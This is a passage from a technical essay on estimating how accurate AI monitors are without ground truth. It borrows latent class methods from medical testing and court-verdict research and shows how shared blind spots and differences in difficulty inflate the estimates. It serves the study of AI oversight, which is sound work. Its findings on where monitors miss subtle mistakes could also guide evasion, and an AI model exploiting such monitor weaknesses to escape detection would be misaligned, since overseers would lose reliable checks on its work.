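The estimate that judges convict none of the defendants who are not guilty is very imprecise. Its standard error is 40 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with judges convicting half of them. The estimates for guilty defendants are much more precise, probably because most defendants who reach trial are guilty.

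Spencer doubts that the error rates were constant, because cases vary in difficulty and in the strength of the evidence. Spencer analysed 271 trials from 2000 and 2001 with a different latent class model, which included judges' and juries' ratings of the evidence, and estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were not guilty and that judges would have convicted 37%. Spencer warns against generalising from that sample, and the two sets of trials are half a century apart. Still, the contrast with 0.9% and zero is a reason not to rely on either set of estimates.

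### Do error rates stay constant?

In medicine, a test's error rates often change with the base rate. In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests, sorting the studies within each meta-analysis into quarters by base rate. In the quarter with the highest base rates, the odds that a test detected a sick person were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times those in the lowest quarter. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest quarter would therefore have a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81% in the highest.

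One explanation is that specialist clinics see more sick people than family doctors do, and their cases are more severe and so easier to detect. Murad and colleagues add that imperfect reference tests may account for part of the pattern. Differences between groups can be large. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result was 17 times as likely in the sick as in the healthy among people with lower blood pressure, but only 3.8 times as likely among people with higher blood pressure.

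The false alarm rate can also differ between groups. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of brucellosis in Tanzanian livestock, points out that other infections can trigger the same antibody tests and may be more common in some herds than in others.

The method's requirements are therefore hard to meet together. It works best with groups whose base rates are far apart, but such groups are also more likely to have different error rates.

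For AI monitors, task difficulty and failure type take the place of severity. A company could easily create two groups by collecting the work of a weak agent and a strong one, but the monitor's sensitivity could then differ greatly between them. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while strong models tend to build a coherent argument on an early mistake.

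Sorting the items into easy and hard problems changes specificity instead. Zhou and colleagues found that monitors accepted correct solutions less often as problems became harder, partly because the monitors worked out their own answers and got them wrong. Their ability to reject wrong solutions showed no consistent trend with difficulty. The models in these experiments are now old, but more recent studies still find large differences between types of failure:

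- In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), AI judges scored 0.83 to 0.93 at telling faulty clinical actions from sound ones when the fault was a wrong patient, dose, unit or code. They scored 0.45 to 0.74 when a step was missing or the evidence was misused.
- In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that assessed only the outcome of an AI agent's work caught 34% of the runs in which the agent had used the wrong tool. Judges that examined each step caught all of them.
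- In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), every judge, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, was close to chance on one set of reasoning problems that did not involve arithmetic.

A monitor's sensitivity in a group is its average detection rate over the types of failure there. Its sensitivity can therefore differ between two groups with different mixes of failure types, even if it detects each type at the same rate in both.

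### How a shift in difficulty biases the estimates

We can use the formulas to calculate how far off the estimates would be. Suppose two equally good monitors review one group in which 40% of the items are bad and another in which 10% are. In the first scenario below, a stronger agent wrote the 10% group, and its mistakes are harder to spot. In the second, the 40% group consists of harder tasks, on which the monitors reject more of the correct work. Conditional independence holds in both scenarios, and the estimates use exact frequencies, so there is no sampling error.

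| | Subtler mistakes: truth | Subtler mistakes: estimate | Harder tasks: truth | Harder tasks: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, group 1 | 40% | 37% | 40% | 59% |
| Base rate, group 2 | 10% | 3% | 10% | 14% |
| Sensitivity, group 1 | 80% | 83% | 80% | 68% |
| Sensitivity, group 2 | 50% | 83% | 80% | 68% |
| Specificity, group 1 | 90% | 88% | 80% | 92% |
| Specificity, group 2 | 90% | 88% | 90% | 92% |

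The consequences are worst when the stronger agent's mistakes are subtler. Of 1,000 items from that agent, 100 are bad, and each monitor misses 50 of them. According to the estimates, only about 29 are bad and each monitor misses 5. The estimated sensitivity is higher than both of the true values, 80% and 50%. As with three monitors, the company could not detect the error from the counts.

Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard simulated the same problem in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) and found that the estimated sensitivity is biased towards its value in the group with the higher base rate, which supplies most of the data on sick individuals. In Hui and Walter's example, about 98% of the people with tuberculosis were in the sanatorium. The estimated miss rates therefore describe sanatorium patients and might not have held for the 15 or so infected people in the school district.

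Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, tested the method on machine classifiers, using data for which they knew the right answers. Two classifiers used different columns of US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and men and women formed the two groups. The estimated false-alarm rates were 0.8% and 1.0%, but the true rates were 5.8% and 9.4%. The estimated miss rates were 39% and 21%, but the true rates were 55% and 48%. All four true values lay outside the 95% intervals. The published error rates combine men and women, so they don't show how much of the bias came from error rates that differed between the sexes and how much from mistakes that the classifiers shared.

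The method did better on 369 breast tumours, which Slote and Lee split into two groups by running a clustering algorithm on the tumours' measurements. Three of the four estimated error rates were within about three percentage points of the truth, and the fourth was ten points off. The base rate estimates were worse, at 82% malignant in one group and 3.5% in the other, when the true shares were 63.5% and 12.2%. Grouping tumours by their appearance may have caused this. A malignant tumour in the mostly benign group probably looks benign, so it is hard to detect, and a benign tumour in the mostly malignant group is hard to recognise as benign. Both base rate errors are in the direction expected from the two scenarios in the table.

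### Choosing groups for AI monitors

A sound design needs groups whose base rates differ for a reason unrelated to how hard the items are to judge. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the IDvet serological test for Mycoplasma bovis* comes close to this with cattle in New Zealand. It compares the North and South Islands because the infection spreads mainly when farmers move livestock, usually within one island. A comparable case for AI monitors might be an agent that does the same work for two departments and makes the same types of mistake in the same proportions, but makes more mistakes in one department. The monitors should not see which group an item belongs to, because they might flag items from one group more readily.

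A company could also create a high base rate by planting faults in some of the items. It would then have to make the planted faults as hard to find as the natural ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the natural ones look like.

Quality should also be the only thing that makes both monitors flag one group more than the other. If one group has longer answers and both monitors tend to flag long answers, the model's hidden status will partly reflect length, and the estimates will describe how well the monitors agree about something other than quality. Bertrand, Bénichou and colleagues (2005), in *Hui and Walter's latent-class reference-free approach*, compared the method with standard ones and concluded that it may be more useful for assessing agreement than diagnostic performance.

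A third group makes it possible to test whether the error rates are constant, because it adds three numbers and only one unknown, leaving two more numbers than unknowns. If no single set of error rates fits all three groups, at least one monitor behaves differently in one of them. A good fit does not establish conditional independence, because monitors with correlated errors can also behave the same way in every group.

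With many groups, researchers can also fit the model separately to different parts of the data. de Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, did this for 1,473 cattle from 13 districts, first by region and then by age. One test's estimated sensitivity was 91% in young cattle, 94% in adults and 86% in old ones. The researchers judged the tests' performance very consistent because the uncertainty intervals overlapped. But the interval for old cattle ran from 66% to 99%, so the comparison could have missed a substantial difference.

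Another option is to let the error rates vary between groups. *Hui and Walter's latent-class model extended to estimate diagnostic test properties* gives each test an average sensitivity and specificity and lets individual herds deviate from them. Two groups are too few to estimate such deviations, so this option requires many groups or outside information about how large the deviations can be.

### How many items does the method need?

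The number of items needed depends heavily on the gap between the two groups' base rates. The table shows how many items each group needs for the standard error of a monitor's estimated sensitivity to fall to five percentage points. The figures use the standard large-sample approximation for two monitors that each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| Base rates | Items needed in each group |
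|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 720 |
| 25% and 20% | 25,000 |
| 3% and 1% | 210,000 |

This makes rare failures even harder to study, because two low base rates can't be far apart.

Showing that a test has very high specificity can take a very large sample. Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018) examined this problem in *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, when they planned a trial of a tuberculosis test for vaccinated cattle. Earlier modelling had found that the test needed a specificity of at least 99.85%, or farmers would have to cull too many healthy animals. Even with a gold standard, showing that a test with a true specificity of 99.9% exceeds this minimum would take at least 20,000 samples. Measuring a sensitivity of 75% to within five points would take only 320 infected animals, but at a base rate of 1%, it would take a herd of about 32,000 to contain that many.

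Rydevik and colleagues then simulated the trial without a gold standard, using two conditionally independent tests and base rates of 5% and 20% among unvaccinated animals. With 50,000 animals, they could expect to estimate sensitivity to within about five percentage points and specificity to within about 0.4 points. The margin for specificity is too wide to tell a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. For a monitor that reviews a million good outputs, those rates would mean 1,000 and 5,000 false alarms. Adding a pilot study of animals with known status improved the precision, but 50,000 animals were still not enough to show that the specificity was above 99.85%.

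The false alarms are hard to count because they are mixed in with infected animals that the other test missed. Among 10,000 animals with a base rate of 5%, a test with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 99.9% would be the only one to flag about 94 of the infected animals and 9 or 10 of the healthy ones. The model has to estimate the number of false alarms from the total of about 103, and chance variation in that total is as large as the number of false alarms.

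A study would need roughly half as many animals if it assumed that the tests work equally well in vaccinated and unvaccinated animals. Rydevik and colleagues advise against assuming this without good reason. If the error rates differ, the extra precision is misleading, and the shared estimate is too high for one set of animals and too low for the other.

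## How do shared mistakes distort the estimates?

Three monitors, or two monitors with two groups of items, give a unique answer only if the monitors make their mistakes independently. When monitors share mistakes, the formulas still return error rates that usually look normal. But these estimates are wrong, and they are usually too low for the monitors that share mistakes.

### Why shared mistakes count as accuracy

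Shared mistakes give A and B a second reason, besides the true status of the items, to agree more often than chance predicts. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, write ξ for the covariance between two tests among sick people and ε for the covariance among healthy people. For monitors, ξ is positive if A and B tend to miss the same bad items, and ε is positive if they tend to raise false alarms on the same good items. The covariance in the company's spreadsheet is then

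cov(A,B) = π(1 − π) J(A) J(B) + πξ + (1 − π)ε

The independence model sets ξ and ε to zero, so it attributes all of the covariance to the two monitors' accuracy, J(A) and J(B).

Shared mistakes also distort the estimates for monitors that don't share them. In the three-monitor formulas, cov(A,B) is in the numerator for J(A) and J(B) but in the denominator for J(C). If mistakes shared by A and B double cov(A,B), then at a given base rate the estimated J rises by 41% for A and B and falls by 29% for C, even though C's verdicts have not changed. C now agrees with A and B much less than they agree with each other, which under the model can only mean that C is a worse monitor.

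The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Subtil and colleagues point out that ξ is negative when two tests detect different subgroups of the sick. If one monitor is good at finding security flaws and another at finding logic errors, each will tend to catch what the other misses, and the formulas will underrate both.

### Two monitors that always agree

In the earlier example of 10,000 items, the base rate was 20%, and monitors A, B and C each had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. This example uses the same values, but B always gives the same verdict as A. C still makes its mistakes independently.

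| | Items | Truly bad | Truly good | C flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B flag | 2,400 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,360 |
| A and B pass | 7,600 | 400 | 7,200 | 1,040 |

Each monitor still flags 24% of the items. C's covariance with A and with B is still 0.0784, but the covariance between A and B has more than doubled:

cov(A,B) = 0.24 − 0.24² = 0.1824

T = 0.0408

V = 0.0408 / (√0.1824 × 0.0784) = 1.22

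π = 1/2 − √(1/4 − 1/(4 + V²)) = 0.24

J(A) = J(B) = √(0.1824 / 0.1824) = 1

J(C) = 0.0784 / 0.1824 = 0.43

The model estimates that A and B are perfect, that C has a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 86%, and that 24% of the items are bad. In reality, all three monitors are equally good, and a third of the items that A and B flag are fine.

In the model, "bad" has come to mean "flagged by A and B". By that definition, C misses 1,040 of the 2,400 bad items, but 720 of those are good items that C correctly passed. C also seems to raise 1,040 false alarms among the other 7,600 items, but 320 of those are bad items that A and B both missed. A company that trusted these estimates might drop C, its only source of independent information, and keep both A and B, though either would do the same work alone.

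### Monitors that sometimes agree for the wrong reason

Partial overlap between two monitors is harder to notice than complete agreement. In the next table, B copies A's verdict on a random share of the items and judges the rest independently. The true values are the same in every row, and the estimates again use exact frequencies.

| B copies A on | Base rate | Sensitivity, A and B | Specificity, A and B | Sensitivity, C | Specificity, C |
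|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No items (the truth) | 20% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| A quarter of items | 22% | 85% | 93% | 70% | 89% |
| Half of items | 23% | 91% | 96% | 64% | 88% |
| All items | 24% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 86% |

When B copies a quarter of A's verdicts, the two agree on 84% of the items, compared with 79% if they were independent. A company could easily mistake the higher agreement for a sign that both monitors are slightly better. But even this much copying lowers C's estimated sensitivity by ten percentage points.

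Hui and Walter's two-group method has the same weakness. According to Torrance's *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (1994), the statistician P. M. Vacek showed in 1985 that shared errors can make the estimated error rates too low and bias the estimated base rates in either direction. Both effects appear if B copies a quarter of A's verdicts and the two review one group with a base rate of 40% and another with a base rate of 10%. The method then estimates the first base rate slightly too low, at 39.5%, and the second too high, at 12.7%.

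The estimated sensitivity and specificity of A and B are exactly the same as in the second row of the table, because C takes the place of the second group. Its verdicts divide the items into a flagged set and a passed set with different base rates, and the three-monitor formulas compare A and B across the two sets.

### Why rare failures make the bias worse

Torrance studied how the bias in the estimates depends on the base rate when two of three observers share mistakes. In the case below, all three observers miss 10% of sick people and raise false alarms on 25% of healthy people. The first two share as many mistakes as Torrance's model of dependence allows, so their mistakes have a correlation of 0.2 among sick people and 0.5 among healthy people.

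| | True value | Estimate at a base rate of 40% | Estimate at a base rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% or 5% | 42.4% | 17.6% |
| Miss rate, sharing pair | 10% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Miss rate, third observer | 10% | 19.9% | 47.1% |
| False-alarm rate, sharing pair | 25% | 16.2% | 12.9% |
| False-alarm rate, third observer | 25% | 29.5% | 23.0% |

At the lower base rate, the estimated number of sick people is more than three times the true number. The third observer seems to miss almost half of the sick people. The standard error of the estimated base rate is only two percentage points, so a conventional confidence interval would exclude the true value of 5% by a wide margin.

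The covariance formula explains the difference. The part that reflects accuracy contains the factor π(1 − π), which shrinks as the base rate falls, while the growing number of healthy people leads to more shared false alarms. Shared mistakes account for 38% of the covariance between the first two observers at a base rate of 40%, and 82% at a base rate of 5%. The model then mistakes many healthy people for sick ones because both observers flagged them, and it counts the third observer as wrong for not flagging them.

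Even modest copying can greatly distort the estimates for monitors that look for rare failures. If B copies A on a quarter of the items and the true base rate is 1%, the model estimates a base rate of 4.7% and a sensitivity of 24% for C, whose true sensitivity is 80%.

Shared errors distort the estimates less when false alarms are rarer. When Torrance lowered the false-alarm rate to 10% and kept the base rate at 40%, the estimated base rate was almost exactly right, and the estimated miss rate for the two observers who shared errors was 7.3%, against a true 10%. *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* (Torrance-Rynard and Walter, 1997), the published study that followed, concludes that the bias is often relatively small but may be more serious when both prevalence and specificity are low, as in population screening. Torrance also found that adding a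 fourth, independent observer reduced the bias.

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated the dependence between two tests that arises when a characteristic of the patient affects both. Ignoring this dependence generally caused little bias, even when the characteristic's effect was moderate.

Moderate differences in difficulty between bad items distort the estimates only a little, but a blind spot that two monitors share can distort them a lot. This is because the covariance between the two monitors grows with the square of the gap between their catch rates on easy and hard items. Suppose half of the bad items are easy and half are hard, and monitors A and B each catch 90% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. If A and B share no false alarms and a third monitor, C, catches easy and hard items at the same rate, the estimated sensitivity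 of A and B is 81.4%, close to the true average of 80%. If A and B instead catch all of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, the true average is still 80%, but the estimate rises to 85.7%.

### What does the model mean by "bad"?

The independence model finds two categories within which the monitors' verdicts are independent. Someone then labels the categories "good" and "bad", but the model itself contains no definition of a bad item. Spencer therefore distinguishes the latent class, which the model finds, from the true class, which people care about. If three monitors all respond to how polished an answer looks, the latent class labeled "bad" may be closer to "clumsy" than to "wrong".

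Researchers may even have to decide what counts as the true class. Spencer asks what the correct verdict is when a defendant committed the crime but the evidence is too weak to prove it. The verdict would be guilty on the facts but not guilty under the rules of proof. A latent class model of judges' and juries' verdicts estimates error rates without specifying which of these standards defines an error. Pepe and Janes raise a similar objection to the method in medicine, arguing that it is unclear what a test's accuracy means if nobody has defined the disease clinically.

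Spencer divides the error in an estimated error rate into three parts. The first is sampling error, which is the only part that shrinks as the number of items grows and normally the only part that standard errors cover. The second comes from a wrong model or a flawed selection of items. The third, which Spencer calls invalidity, is the difference between a monitor's error rate measured against the latent class and its error rate measured against the true class.

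### When the estimated error rates are too low

In 1988 Uebersax gave conditions under which invalidity always makes monitors look better than they are. Spencer's version of the result has two conditions:

- The monitor does at least as well as chance at detecting the latent class. In other words, its estimated miss rate and estimated false-alarm rate add up to no more than 1.
- Within each latent class, the monitor's verdict does not depend on the item's true status. Once you know which category the model puts an item in, learning whether the item is really bad tells you nothing more about how the monitor will judge it.

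If both hold, the monitor's true miss rate and true false-alarm rate are at least as high as the model's values for them. The proof takes one line. Let q be the share of truly good items that belong to the model's "bad" class. Then

true false-alarm rate = (1 − q) × estimated false-alarm rate + q × estimated sensitivity

This is a weighted average of the estimated sensitivity and the estimated false-alarm rate. By the first condition, the estimated sensitivity is at least as high as the estimated false-alarm rate, so the average cannot be lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. The same argument works for misses.

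In the example of the two monitors that always agree, A's estimated false-alarm rate is 0% and its estimated sensitivity is 100%. The model puts 10% of the truly good items in its "bad" class, so A's true false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10%.

The result does not cover C, which fails the second condition. Among the items that A and B flag, C flags 80% of the bad ones and only 10% of the good ones, so its verdict depends heavily on the truth even within the latent class. C's estimated error rates are too high. The second condition therefore excludes the most useful kind of monitor, one whose verdicts carry information about the truth that the others' verdicts don't. The estimates are enough to confirm the first condition, but checking the second requires ground truth.

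The result also applies to error rates, not to the number of mistakes. Because the model's estimate of the base rate may also be wrong, the model can overstate the number of false alarms while understating their rate. Spencer notes that this matters for criminal justice, where the jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Even if both estimated error rates are too low, we cannot tell from them whether the estimated ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions is too high or too low.

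Spencer extends the result to verdicts that also depend on known features of each case, such as how strong the evidence looks. Under a somewhat longer list of conditions, the data then give a lower limit on the true error rate. The limit for false alarms falls below the model's estimate only if the monitor would raise fewer false alarms on good items if they had the same features as the bad ones.

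For juries in the 271 trials from 2000 and 2001, the limit almost equals the estimated false-conviction rate of 25%, so Spencer treats that estimate as optimistic, meaning the true rate is probably at least as high. For judges, the limit is only about 19%, so the true rate could be well below the estimated 37%. Spencer also constructs an artificial case that breaks the conditions, in which the estimated false-alarm rate is close to 100% but the true rate is about 50%.

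### Hearing tests on 666 people

Pepe and Janes had results from three hearing tests that 666 people took, along with a gold standard for who was impaired. They fitted the independence model to the test results alone and compared its estimates with the gold standard.

| | False-alarm rate: estimate | False-alarm rate: truth | Miss rate: estimate | Miss rate: truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
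| Test 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| Test 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

All six estimated error rates are far too low. The first test's true J is only 0.26, but the model estimates it at 0.71, which makes the test seem to flag impaired people much more often than healthy ones. The model also overestimates the share of impaired people, at 54% instead of 42%.

The cause is easy to find once the truth is known. All three tests missed 38 of the 277 impaired people and wrongly flagged 76 of the 389 healthy ones. With the same error rates and independent mistakes, those numbers would have been about 9 and 30. The model treats such unanimous results as nearly conclusive:

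| Positive tests | People | Impaired, according to the model | Really impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 207 | 99% | 63% |
| None | 162 | 1% | 23% |

The model's probabilities suggest calling a person impaired if at least two tests are positive. Pepe and Janes found that this rule misclassifies 42% of the healthy people and 30% of the impaired ones. A statistical test that used each person's true status decisively rejected conditional independence, which would have been impossible with only the results of the three tests.

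### Failing grades and university records

The second comparison comes from a survey by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), whose results Spencer reports. They asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about bad grades. In the model, each question was a test for whether the person had ever received a D or an F at the university, whose records showed the true answer.

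| Question | False "yes": estimate | False "yes": truth | False "no": estimate | False "no": truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you ever receive a D or an F? | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 1.2% | 1.8% | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| What was your worst grade? | 3.2% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 25.0% |

The estimates for false "yes" answers are close to the truth. One is slightly too high, which Spencer suggests could be chance or a sign that the model is wrong in some other way. The estimates for false "no" answers to the first and third questions are more than ten times too low.

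About a quarter of the graduates with a D or an F did not report it when asked directly, and the model's estimates imply that largely the same people failed to report it on both questions. Since their answers were consistent, the model counted most of them as people without a bad grade, so its latent class is closer to people who admit to a bad grade than to people who got one. The error rates in the table imply that about 60% of the graduates had received a D or an F, but the model's estimate is about 45%.

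The model did correctly rank the second question as missing the most bad grades, which it may have done because some people do not think of a D as unsatisfactory or failing. It also ranked the three hearing tests correctly by miss rate, and almost correctly by false-alarm rate. A ranking can still be correct when all of the tests share mistakes to a similar degree, but it fails when only some of them do. For example, A, B and C were equally accurate, but the model ranked C far behind the other two.

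## Can the data reveal which monitors share errors?

If shared errors distort the estimates, statisticians can try to include them in the model. Every way of doing so adds unknowns that must also be determined from the patterns of verdicts. With three monitors, the independence model already uses all the free numbers, but with four it leaves six, so there seems to be room for some additional unknowns.

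### Ways to model shared errors

The most direct method is to model the covariance between one pair of monitors, A and B, by estimating ξ and ε along with the error rates instead of setting them to zero. For bad items, the model adds ξ to the probability that both monitors flag the item and to the probability that both pass it. It subtracts ξ from the probability of each of the two ways they can disagree, so each monitor's sensitivity stays the same. ε works the same way for good items.

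Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, give the upper limit of ξ as the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product. For two monitors that each catch 60% of the bad items, the limit is 0.24. If each catches 95%, the limit is only 0.0475, because they miss few items, so few misses can overlap. For more than two tests, such limits rarely have a simple formula, according to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*.

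A shared random effect better represents differences in difficulty. Each item has a hidden score u, which follows a standard bell curve and measures how easy the item is to judge. A monitor flags a bad item with probability Φ(a + bu), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The constant b measures how strongly difficulty affects the monitor, and the monitor's overall sensitivity is Φ(a/√(1 + b²)). With b = 1 and an overall sensitivity of 80%, the monitor catches 88% of the bad items of average difficulty, 99% of those one standard deviation easier and 58% of those one standard deviation harder. In this model, monitors make independent errors on items with the same score, but across all items their misses cluster on the hard ones.

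Statisticians can give all monitors the same b or give each its own. The version with separate values is called the latent trait model. A single score cannot describe a panel in which A and B share one blind spot and C and D share another. The latent class multivariate probit model can describe such a panel because it has a separate correlation for every pair of monitors, both among bad items and among good ones.

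A model can also include more kinds of item. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021) describes a "finite mixture" model from Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004). In this model, every monitor flags the most obvious bad items and passes the most obvious good ones, and the monitors make independent errors on the rest. If half of the bad items are obvious and a monitor catches 60% of the others, its sensitivity is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%.

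The table shows how many unknowns each model has. The fourth column applies to three models that each add two unknowns: a covariance term for one pair, a random effect with the same b for all monitors, and the finite mixture. All three allow monitors to share errors on both bad and good items.

| Monitors | Free numbers | Independence | Two extra unknowns | Latent trait | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
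| 3 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 15 | 25 | 43 |

Even a random effect with a single extra unknown requires a fourth test, as *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* notes for tests that detect the gut bacterium Campylobacter. If monitors could share errors in any way, R monitors would give 2^(R+1) − 1 unknowns, more than twice the number of free numbers in the data. Adding monitors never closes this gap, so the statistician always has to restrict how monitors can share errors.

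Bayesian priors on the error rates can make implausible rates less likely, but they don't add any unknowns or verdicts. The choice among the remaining explanations may still depend more on the prior than on the verdicts, as it does with two monitors.

Priors on the strength of the dependence also matter, and their consequences are easy to overlook. In *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) found that the prior Keddie and colleagues used in their simulations implied a median correlation of 0.23 between tests, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.82. Keddie and colleagues did not appear to have considered this.

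### Different models, same fit

Albert and Dodd found that a model with the wrong kind of dependence can give biased estimates of sensitivity, specificity and the base rate. With few tests, it may also fit the results about as well as the right model does. Comparing the models' likelihoods (how probable each model makes the observed results) may then fail to separate them, and so may other checks. The NIH, the US medical research agency, summarises the finding by calling competing models "generally nearly impossible to distinguish".

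Two models can even fit the same data perfectly while disagreeing about which monitors share errors. Suppose four monitors, A, B, C and D, each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, 20% of the items are bad, and B copies A's verdict on a random quarter of the items. The table compares this true model with another in which C and D share errors and A and B don't.

| | A and B share errors (the truth) | C and D share errors |
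|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 22% |
| Sensitivity, A and B | 80% | 85% |
| Specificity, A and B | 90% | 93% |
| Sensitivity, C and D | 80% | 70% |
| Specificity, C and D | 90% | 89% |

Before rounding, both explanations predict the same frequency for each of the 16 patterns of verdicts. We can see why by treating the verdicts of A and B as one combined verdict with four possible values, and those of C and D as another. This leaves only two "monitors", which allow a range of solutions. Assuming that C and D are independent gives the true solution from this range, while assuming that A and B are independent gives the other one.

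Each model has 11 unknowns, fewer than the 15 free numbers in the data, and gives a unique answer apart from its mirror image. If the company knew which pair shared errors, it could calculate the correct error rates. Unlimited data would rule out the other four pairs but would not show which of these two shares errors. Adding a fifth, independent monitor, E, would not fully solve the problem, because the verdicts would also fit a model in which C, D and E all share errors with one another. The company would have to argue that a pair is more likely to share errors than a trio.

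Telling the different kinds of dependence apart takes many tests. Koukounari and colleagues report that statisticians typically find it very difficult to distinguish a random effect from a finite mixture with ten tests or fewer, and few medical studies have even ten. Larger panels help because the share of monitors that flag an item shows how suspicious it looks to them. With enough monitors, a smooth spread of difficulty looks different from a block of items on which all the monitors agree.

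However, even an unlimited panel can't show which items are bad. Suppose that 10% of items are of a kind that each monitor flags 95% of the time, another 10% are of a kind it flags 50% of the time, and the remaining 80% are of a kind it flags 5% of the time. The items that half of the monitors flag could be code with subtle bugs, or correct code in an unusual style.

| | Disputed items are bad | Disputed items are good |
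|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 72.5% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 90% |

Both answers fit the verdicts exactly, however many monitors there are. A model that assumes difficulty follows a bell curve may favour one of them, but only because of that assumption.

### Is a wrong dependence model better than none?

Keddie and colleagues compared three random-effect models with the independence model in simulations. When the tests were dependent, the independence model gave biased estimates, and its uncertainty intervals often excluded the true values. The more general models lost little precision. Keddie and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure whether it exists.

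Cerullo and colleagues found that allowing for dependence between tests can backfire if the model assumes the wrong kind. They simulated tests with five dependence structures, ranging from complete independence to correlations that differed widely between pairs. The latent trait model did acceptably on data that matched its assumptions, but when the correlations differed widely, it failed and sometimes did worse than the model that assumed independence. The multivariate probit model did best overall.

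With only four monitors, that model has more unknowns than the data have degrees of freedom, so its priors must supply some of the information. Cerullo and colleagues also found that when the tests had high sensitivity, models could estimate accuracy well even if they estimated the correlations poorly, because the tests had few misses to share.

Koukounari and colleagues also ran extensive simulations, but Cerullo and colleagues found an error in their code. The random effect should have been the same for all tests on a person, but it differed from test to test, so it created no dependence between the tests. Koukounari and colleagues' results for the random-effect model are therefore unusable.

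### Residual correlations often point to the wrong pair

A common way to look for shared errors is to fit the independence model and then, for each pair of tests, subtract the correlation it predicts from the correlation in the results. The difference is called a residual correlation, and a large one is supposed to show that the two tests share errors.

Okkaoglu and colleagues tried using residual correlations on 504,000 simulated data sets with four tests, in which only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, and only among sick people. The data sets covered 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and strength of dependence. In the 94% of data sets for which the software reached a stable answer, residual correlations flagged tests 1 and 2 only 12.1% of the time, but flagged tests 3 and 4, which shared no errors, 64.9% of the time. The results were worse at the higher of the two strengths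 of dependence, with figures of 9.2% and 74.3%.

The next table helps explain this. It comes from a scenario in which all four tests had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and half of the people were sick.

| Pair | Actual agreement | Agreement predicted by the independence model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests 1 and 2 | 87% | 86% |
| Tests 3 and 4 | 82% | 79% |
| Any other pair | 82% | 82% |

As in the three-monitor examples, the independence model overrates the two tests that share errors and underrates the others. It then predicts too little agreement between tests 3 and 4, so the residual correlation appears between those two. In this scenario, residual correlations flagged the wrong pair in 99.9% of the data sets and the right one in 0.1%.

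The check did work when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2, flagging the right pair every time. But the independence model's estimates were already unbiased in that scenario, so the company would have had little need for the check.

Residual correlations and two standard tests of fit were better at detecting that there was a problem somewhere. They detected one in 65% to 74% of the data sets overall, but in only 42% to 59% of those with 500 people. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of independence. In one scenario with 2,000 people, a standard test of fit detected a problem only 25% of the time, even though the model overestimated the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2.

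Across all scenarios, the median overestimate of these sensitivities was 9.4 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true sensitivities only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, this fell to about 5%, because more data made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true values.

Okkaoglu and colleagues say that researchers should ideally use their knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones to treat as dependent. For AI monitors, this might include knowing which ones share a developer, an underlying model or a prompt.

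### Finding groups in a large panel

A larger panel provides more comparisons. The method in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) assumes that classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, fall into groups and that each group gets information about the truth only through its own hidden "teacher". Classifiers with the same teacher can share errors, but the teachers err independently.

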